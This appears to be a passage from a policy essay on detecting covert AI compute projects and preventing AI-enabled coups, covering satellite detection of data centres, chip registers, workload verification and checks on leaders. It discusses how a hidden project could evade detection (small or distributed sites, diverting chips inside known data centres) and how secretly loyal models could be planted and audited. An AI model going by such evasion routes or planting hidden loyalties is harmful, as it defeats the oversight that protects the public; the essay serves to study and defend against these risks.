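The project also needs people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) mentions AI researchers, data centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors. Most of them wouldn't need to know what the chips were for. But a technician who services industrial chillers at a supposed grain warehouse has reason to be suspicious, which may be enough to start an investigation.

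A government can put $700 million into a classified budget, but a company head would have to explain the spending to his finance department and auditors. A hidden building is therefore mainly an option for states.

### What satellites and permits reveal

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes a map of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

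The researchers count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, then use that to work out the building's power supply. They estimate the number of chips from the power supply and what they know about the owner's purchases. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

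Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes images of a Meta data centre in Utah that show cars parked at the entrances and coloured streaks from moving fans.

These methods can give wrong results. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated that it used 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard data center design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

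Permits supply some of the missing information. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Companies' own announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies.

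Epoch AI's success is only weak evidence that it could find a secret site. It usually learns about data centres from news reports, company announcements and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. A military project would produce no press release and perhaps no public permit. Epoch AI's map is incomplete even for ordinary commercial sites. In November 2026 it estimated that the map covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. An intelligence service has better satellites and can recruit informants, but it would be looking for a site whose owners were trying to hide it.

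### How large a site could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing, and allows roughly one kilowatt for each.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Chance of recognising it from a satellite |
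|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | Good, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Practically none |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one public experiment with software that classified satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows what public tools can do, not the smallest site an intelligence service could find.

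The 20,000-chip project is above the limit today but may not stay there. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing leading AI supercomputers did per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 each year, while Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of about 1.6 a year for individual chips. At those rates, the computing that now takes 30 megawatts would take 10 in two to four years. Better algorithms would also let a small site do more. It is therefore getting easier to hide a project as powerful as today's leading one. Whichever project is the world's most powerful at the time is getting harder to hide, because the largest projects' power needs have doubled every year.

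Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain for projects of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A site might be underground or under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it was unclear whether underwater sites could be large enough to train leading models, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

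Sales records can also be used to set an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total. Those chips probably have many different owners, so the largest secret cluster is probably smaller than that.

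*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario recommending how governments should manage AI, gives a lower estimate. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put their chips under joint supervision. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, according to the estimate as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes both countries carry out their plans competently. The project's researchers say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

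*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, says a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is reassuring about a contest between superpowers, but less so about a ruler who wants to overpower his own country's courts and opposition, because he may need a much less capable system.

Published estimates of how long a covert site would stay hidden are much rarer than estimates of how large it could be. If construction took 18 months and a foreign service had an independent 10 per cent chance of recognising the site each month, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding the site before it opened. At 2 per cent a month, the chance would be about 30 per cent. A government could avoid most of the construction period by putting the chips in an existing factory that already had plenty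 of power and cooling.

A project could also divide its chips between many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers are increasingly successful at training AI across separate clusters. But every extra site needs a building, a power supply and somebody to repair the machines. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. To stay under that limit, a project with 20,000 H100s would need 1,250 sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network of tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, would give whistleblowers many opportunities. A project split between twenty sites would be much easier to staff, but each site would exceed the limit.

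### Secret work in a known data centre

A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. The same building, with the same fans running, could be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or plan a coup. Epoch AI says that even when it has analysed a site perfectly, it sometimes doesn't know who uses it or how much of it they use, because companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

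This secrecy is usually lawful. Companies don't want competitors to know what they are training, and customers expect privacy. Someone with a criminal purpose can benefit from the same confidentiality without having to arrange it.

The head of a company may also need only a small part of its site. If he diverted 1 per cent of 200,000 chips, he would have 2,000 chips using about 3 megawatts. An outsider would have trouble noticing that in the power consumption of a 300-megawatt site, especially since the chips would use roughly the same power for lawful work. A separate building with 2,000 chips would at least have its own address and electricity supply for an outsider to notice.

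*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, mostly at the AI risk organisation Apollo Research, examines what could happen when companies use their most advanced AI privately. They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every new system starts this way, but Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most capable may never reach the public, because a company could gain more by using them for its own AI research than by selling access.

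They describe how this could end in a loss of democratic control. A company uses its best system to automate AI research, and each better system that results speeds up the research further. Outsiders see only the products the company releases, so its real abilities could far exceed what governments believe. The company could then accumulate economic and political power that nobody detects or restrains, and disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

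The argument depends on AI research speeding up a great deal once AI does most of it, which was a forecast when Stix and colleagues wrote. They also admit that little public information exists about how companies use their systems internally. This is a problem in itself, as they say, but it also means that their scenario rests more on incentives than on observed behaviour. The weakest step in the argument may be from having a superior system to holding power, because a company still needs electricity, customers and a government that lets it operate. A plotter inside the company would have to act before the company lost any of these.

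The law may already cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. To enforce the law, a regulator would still have to know that the system existed.

### Verifying AI agreements

Most proposals for checking what AI projects do come from research on international agreements to limit dangerous AI development, where governments would want proof that others were complying. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure nobody misuses the chips at supervised sites.

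Tracking new chips looks like the most practical approach, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Chips bought before the register began would be harder to find. Software inside a chip could report its location, but Scher and colleagues warn that owners could refuse the necessary updates and that the security of current chips probably wouldn't withstand an attack by a state.

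Inspectors at a declared data centre could look for hidden rooms and undeclared machines. They could also check the workload by asking the operator for records of its computations and rerunning a random sample to see whether the results matched. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues against relying on simpler checks of totals, such as the amount of computing that went into a model or the share of a site's capacity used for training. Such checks could catch a company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations, an example from Baker and colleagues, but they wouldn't catch one that hid a forbidden project inside a plausible budget.

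A government could also make some uses impractical without knowing what the chips were doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a developer couldn't save the improvements a model gains in training, though an existing model could still answer questions.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss | What is unfinished |
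|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before the register began | Tracking that a state can't defeat |
| Inspection | Undeclared machines at a site under suspicion | Sites that nobody suspects | Rules giving inspectors access |
| Workload check | Computations that differ from the operator's records | Harmful use of a model that the rules permit | Secure equipment, installed in every data centre |
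| Staff interview | Projects and purposes that employees know about | Work that only loyal insiders, or AI systems, carry out | Protection for people who answer honestly |

Interviews need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart judge that human sources, including interviews, leaks and spies, could be ready to use within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking research itself and lists 28 possible methods, some aimed at covert projects. It ranks the methods by informally judging their costs and benefits, which suggests that the subject is new.

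Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which in one scheme would include building and installing special hardware. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the verification technology is one to two years away, though its author had recently recommended grants to organisations developing it and may be optimistic. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre.

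These proposals were also designed to stop governments from cheating one another, so they could fail to protect citizens from their own rulers. Suppose a treaty allows a certain model, and a president uses it to work out which judges he could blackmail. A foreign inspector who reran the computation would confirm that the log was genuine. That proof could be very useful to a prosecutor, but the president wouldn't have broken the treaty, and the inspector might not even be allowed to read what he had asked.

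### Buildings and insiders

People with no connection to an AI project, such as a satellite analyst, a utility engineer or a chip salesman, can discover a secret facility without being disloyal to its owner. Secret use of a known facility may be visible only to people with access to the system or its logs, and the person misusing it may employ all of them.

Hiding a building also requires many more people to keep quiet than hiding the misuse of a model. If 500 people build and run a secret site, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. If three engineers know that their company's head is misusing its best model, the chance under the same assumption is about 0.3 per cent. An engineer may be more likely to object than a builder, but would have to be far more likely for the risks to be equal.

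A rival state may see more than the public does. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated in the Trump White House and argued that all the new American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying. If the report is right, a company head could hide a project from his own government but not from China's, which might steal the model rather than warn anybody.

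Since outsiders can't see the workload, Stix and colleagues recommend controls inside the company. The company would decide in advance who could use its most capable systems and for what, and limit each person's access to what their work required. One team would monitor how people used the systems, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy them. Before its staff began to use a new system, the company would describe the system's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies.

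These controls would make it harder for an ordinary employee to misuse a model secretly. They would restrain the head of the company only if he couldn't dismiss the board or exempt himself from the monitoring. Telling the government is a stronger check on him, because he can't withdraw what its officials already know. But a president with ambitions of his own would then also learn which company had the system most worth taking over.

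## Monitoring as a check on the powerful

Information from monitoring powerful people could stop one plot but may help another. For example, a president could exploit an AI company's reports to the government.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes both the dangers and the possible benefits of AI surveillance. AI already helps to analyse surveillance video, and researchers are testing it as a lie detector. If it keeps improving, authoritarian governments could use it to pick dissenters out of vast amounts of data, but it could also help to stop a terrorist with a biological weapon or a group plotting a coup. The paper discusses these uses as part of how a regime could make its values permanent. A ruler who has an army of loyal machines and can find every opponent early might never face a serious challenge again.

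Whether monitoring checks the powerful probably depends on who runs it and who gets the results. A search that finds a general recruiting colleagues for a coup would also find a general asking colleagues to help him refuse an illegal order.

### Watching the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued since the 1990s for reciprocal transparency, in which people can watch those who watch them. His book *The Transparent Society* opens with two cities full of cameras. In the first, citizens must trust the authorities to use the cameras well, while in the second they can also watch the authorities. Brin thinks Singapore resembles the first city, because its police can use data from a national sensor network without a court's approval. His model for the second is Estonia.

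Brin argues that governments and companies will get these tools whatever the public says. He thinks hiding won't work, since a person's walk, iris or hand bones can identify them. Encryption blocks only a few of the methods that secret police have used over the centuries, and an interrogator can force a suspect to give up the password. He therefore thinks people should demand to see what officials do with the information, and points out that Americans have established a right to film the police.

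Estonia's Data Tracker shows citizens who has consulted their records in government registers, when and for what purpose. Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, gives the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity. The penalty is typically no more than €100, but an official at the country's data protection inspectorate says the tracker prevents misuse because staff know their searches leave a record.

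A log can deter widespread snooping even if few people read it. Suppose an official looks up 200 people without good reason, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing and complaining. The chance that at least one of them complains is about 87 per cent. If he looks up only one person, the chance is 1 per cent. A politician or journalist would probably check the log more often than most people, though.

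The tracker excludes data that private companies hold for their own purposes. The owner of each government database has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page. An article by e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital services, lists only four registers, though the number may have grown since.

In 2025 Estonia's chancellor of justice, Ülle Madise, found that government agencies had been getting people's bank data through the enforcement register without a legal basis. The account holders didn't know, according to ERR News' *Newspaper editorials*. Officials had viewed 2,000 bank statements this way, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025). ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies had sent banks tens of thousands of queries since the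 register opened the year before, and that Madise considered the government's proposed correction unconstitutional too.

Kutti's *Right to respect for family and private life* describes a national network of number-plate cameras that also lacked a clear legal basis. The interior ministry suspended their use after Madise and the inspectorate objected, though the inspectorate can't fine public authorities. A lawyer complained that the security service didn't inform people whose conversations it overheard while tapping somebody else, but the interior minister declined to act.

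In the bank case, an independent official with the power to inspect government systems found what ordinary citizens could not see. Estonia's experience therefore supports giving inspectors strong powers more than it supports Brin's hope that millions of citizens can supervise the state directly.

The tracker also does little to expose an interior minister with a secret militia. It shows citizens who has read their files, but not how the minister spent his budget. If it covered police searches, it would also alert him that someone was investigating him. Brin allows an exception for defence and a temporary one for current police investigations. An investigator could then search the minister's records without his knowledge for, say, six months. But the minister's own agency would want the same exception when it searched a journalist's records, so a judge would have to decide who gets it.

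One reader of Brin's blog pointed out that powerful people can silence anyone who watches them too closely, and that the public may care more about whom a politician is sleeping with than about what he does to other people. The forum post *Is spying on our elites enough?* notes that leaks from powerful organisations have only sometimes led to political change. Its author is considering whether to work on helping leaks get out or on social media that nobody can censor, where people could agree on how to respond to the leaks.

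### Preventive surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a different danger, that somebody might invent a way for one person to destroy a city using ordinary materials. If even one person in ten million wanted to do it, there would be about 800 such people in the world, and the threat of punishment wouldn't deter them all. The only reliable protection might be to notice their preparations and stop them.

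Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, describes a system Bostrom has imagined in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and AI monitors the recordings. Bostrom told the newspaper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He argues that if inventions that threaten human survival are possible, a general ability to survive them would require extremely effective policing, supported by mass surveillance. He leaves open whether this would be worth the harm.

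Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could do severe harm. It could protect a despot from rebellion, and a system built only for emergencies would still be there when a worse government took over. He suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve its use. He also argues that a carefully designed system might reduce the risk of tyranny compared with one that a frightened government builds in a hurry after an attack. This is a fair point about timing, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive the attack.

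Bostrom's system would be a poor check on a minister. The cameras would record his visits to the militia only if he wore them, and he could plausibly object that a foreign intelligence service might hack them and listen to cabinet meetings. The case for watching everyone also depends on the threat being one that anyone could pose. A coup usually needs someone with soldiers, police or very capable AI, and alarms about a few office-holders are more likely to be right than alarms about a whole population. A country that mainly feared coups would therefore have much less reason to film everyone.

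### Structured transparency

A sniffer dog can indicate that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) uses this as an example of structured transparency, the enforcement of rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it.

Most surveillance is less selective. A video that shows a suspect in a street also shows everyone else who was there, and anyone with a copy can use it for something else. Appointing an overseer who can see everything creates another body that could misuse the data, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

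Cryptography offers a partial solution. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much public money has gone to a trading company owned by a minister's cousin. Three ministries have paid the company, and each insists that its contracts are confidential. With secure multi-party computation, each ministry splits the amount it paid into three random numbers that add up to that amount, and sends one number to each of three separately controlled computers.

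| Payment, in millions | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | 70 | −50 | 20 | 40 |
| Transport ministry | −10 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Health ministry | 15 | 80 | −35 | 60 |
| Sum that each computer announces | 75 | 35 | 15 | 125 |

The three sums add up to 125 million, although no computer has seen a single payment. If the company reported an income of 50 million to the tax office, the auditor has good reason to investigate. (Real systems use numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that one part reveals nothing about the payment.)

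Trask and colleagues call this input privacy, because the ministries' figures stay hidden during the calculation. Their framework has four other components, and the example needs all of them:

- Output privacy prevents people from working backwards from the answer. Here, two ministries that compared notes could subtract their own payments from 125 million and learn the third.
- Input verification checks that the figures are genuine. The interior ministry could have entered 4 million instead of 40, so the auditor might require a figure that its bank had digitally signed.
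- Output verification checks that the computers did the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance determines who can change the question.

Flow governance matters most for monitoring the powerful. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and note that a company could analyse perfectly encrypted data and use the results to manipulate its customers. A minister could similarly use the auditor's method to find out which companies were funding the opposition.

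Some of these methods also need a great deal of computing power, and Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. Privacy is also harder to protect when finding a plotter than when adding up payments. Differential privacy adds random noise so that one person's data can change the probability of any answer only by a small, fixed factor. This works well for averages, but a search that names a suspect has to depend heavily on his data, so it can't give him this protection.

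### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

A country could make its most powerful AI systems harder for plotters to use, instead of searching for the plotters. Davidson and colleagues recommend starting with rules that AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty, that government systems should not serve a party's interests, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, they suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. They also want these weapons to have an off-switch that works without relying on the AI's judgement.

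Some of these rules would be hard to apply. A company researcher might legitimately build a secretly loyal model to test whether auditors can find it, and her request would look much like a plotter's. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such requests but logging them, so reviewers can later compare them with the person's official duties. Alternatively, the AI could require approval from several people. Reviewers would also look for patterns over many sessions, because each request might seem harmless on its own.

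Auditors would examine the model, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. The company would also calculate a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keep copies in several places. Any later change to the model would change the fingerprint, which would reveal tampering after training but not a loyalty planted earlier.

Davidson and colleagues would share access to AI according to what it can do. They would give many people AI that is good at political strategy, so that nobody gains a large advantage from it. People who protect critical computer systems would get hacking capabilities first. Military capabilities would stay out of public hands, but several government bodies would oversee them. Access for employees and auditors matters most for AI that does AI research, because otherwise someone with a better system could plant loyalties that nobody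 else could find.

They would also divide authority. Inside a company, one team would write the rules for a model, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. The military would buy from several suppliers whose systems used AI from different developers. It would also either limit each officer to controlling a few autonomous weapons or require several people to approve large operations. Contracts would let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government may react when a supplier insists on limits.

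These measures slow research down, and a court could use a company's logs as evidence against it, which gives executives a reason to keep fewer. Davidson and colleagues accept that putting all advanced AI development into one project might protect it better from foreign spies, though it would make a coup easier.

One argument is that powerful people might agree to the safeguards because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, and each has reason to fear the others. This is persuasive while several companies and political parties have a realistic chance of gaining that position, but a leader who already expects to win has much less reason to agree.

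### Laws and promises in 2026

Whistleblower protection is the most developed of these safeguards in law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of leading AI companies who assess or manage safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. To be protected, an engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the head of her company might have to argue that this would eventually hurt people.

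Protection also depends on who receives the report. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress the complaint about President Trump's call to Ukraine's president. Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside government departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

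AI companies have also made promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump said he would choose who would oversee it.

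An evaluator inside a company could act as a check on its head if she could see how he used the most capable models and he couldn't end her access. But an accord about companies' controls would not restrain a president who signs it.

| Safeguard | Can a company head waive it? | Can a head of government waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's rules for its models | Yes, by changing them or using a version without them | Not directly, but he can choose another supplier |
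| A pledge to admit outside evaluators | Yes, by ending their access | It doesn't cover him |
| The White House accord | Yes, at some cost to his reputation | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in law | No, but he can keep evidence from employees | Not alone, but he may be able to dismiss officials who receive reports |
| Oversight by the legislature | No | Not alone, unless his party controls it and lets him |
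| Several suppliers of military AI | No, if he runs only one of them | Yes, unless the law requires it |

The safeguards most likely to hold are those a leader can't remove without someone else's consent. Even these aren't permanent, since a legislature can repeal a law and a head of government can ignore one. But the leader would have to act openly or persuade other people to help, which might warn opponents.

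### Legitimate secrets and blackmail

Governments have good reasons to hide some things, such as the names of spies, the movements of troops or their negotiating positions. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give full information to a limited group and publish a redacted version. The group would include many of the AI project's employees, officials, legislators from all the major parties and expert auditors, who would check that the redactions were justified.

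In practice, overseers often get much less. Barez, Friend and colleagues write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that British and French laws on bulk interception of communications barred oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data. Legislators learned about a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, and an American one for scoring air travellers, only after leaks. They argue that the harm from such systems stays invisible until a whistleblower or a lawsuit forces a government to disclose it.

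Adding overseers also adds people who could misuse what they see. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. An agency that watched every minister and general for signs of a coup could blackmail the people it was supposed to check. Outsiders might also steal the data. Plantera reports that hackers took personal information about 750,000 people, more than half of Estonia's population, from a pharmacy chain's software.

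Structured transparency would reduce this danger by giving investigators an answer without the surrounding data. But twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one person among a million, because each answer can halve the number of candidates, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Further questions could then reveal that person's secrets one at a time. The system would therefore have to limit how many questions anyone could ask and keep a record of them, and someone the questioner didn't control would have to read that record.

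### Capturing the monitor

The most obvious defence against misuse is to require several people to approve each search. Suppose five bodies, such as a court, an opposition-led committee and an ombudsman, each hold a digital key, and a minister has an independent 20 per cent chance of controlling each one. He wants to order improper searches of his rivals and block proper searches of himself. His chance of doing either depends on how many key-holders must approve a search.

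| Approvals needed for a search | Chance that he can order an improper search | Chance that he can block a proper one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring unanimous approval for a search protects a powerful person's rivals very well, but it probably protects the powerful person too. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise if searches that target rivals unfairly and failures to investigate the powerful seem equally serious dangers. A country could also use different rules for different searches. With five approvers, for example, it could require three approvals to find out whether public money had reached a suspicious company, and all five to read a named person's messages.

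The result depends heavily on the key-holders deciding independently. If one president appoints all five and they either all do what he asks or all refuse, his chance of controlling the search goes back to 20 per cent under any of these rules, the same as if one official held the whole cryptographic key.

The software supplier is another possible weak point. If all five bodies use one supplier's program, a hidden change to it could bypass the keys. The bodies would need to have their own engineers inspect the program, or use programs from different suppliers and require their answers to match.

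### Secrecy for those who resist

A monitor that nobody has captured can still harm people who need to hide from the powerful, such as a civil servant who has to meet a journalist to expose the minister's militia, or a dissident who has to find others who agree with her.

Brin would reply that sources can't hide from the state for long. He may be right that they can't hide for a lifetime, but a source may need only a few weeks of secrecy before publication. One of his readers similarly argued that hiding can be useful for a while without being a worthy goal in itself. Whistleblower laws can punish retaliation after a source's name comes out, but they can't reopen an investigation the minister has already shut down.

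Barez and colleagues want researchers to build tools that help citizens resist surveillance, such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time. They admit that this could start an arms race and that platforms might ban the tools. The militia's commander could also use them, but he already has a remote estate and a minister to protect him. A protester may have no other protection, so the tools would probably help her more.

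Officers who receive an unlawful order have an especially difficult problem, because they may need to coordinate their refusal, and monitoring software may flag that as conspiracy. One person can sometimes refuse alone. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of South Korea's intelligence service, testified that President Yoon had told him to help round up politicians during martial law, and that he hadn't complied. But a battalion commander may not dare to refuse unless he knows that others will too. If he calls nine colleagues to ask, and software has an independent 10 per cent chance of flagging each call as conspiracy, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it will flag at least one. The flag would be correct in that he is organising officers against their president, but whether that is a crime or a duty depends on the order, which the software may have no record of.

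Monitoring the use of official power, while leaving private conversations alone, could reduce this danger. Inspectors could check payments from secret funds, orders to armed units, weapons purchases and requests to the most capable AI systems. Office-holders have a weak claim to privacy in these records because the money and authority they are using belong to the public. Dissidents and officers deciding whether to refuse an order would create few of these records.

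Inspectors would miss some plots this way. They wouldn't know about the minister's evening drives to the estate or what he said to the commander there, and they might miss a militia funded entirely with private money. They would have a better chance of finding the public money that went to his cousin's company, as long as he couldn't dismiss them or stop them from telling parliament.
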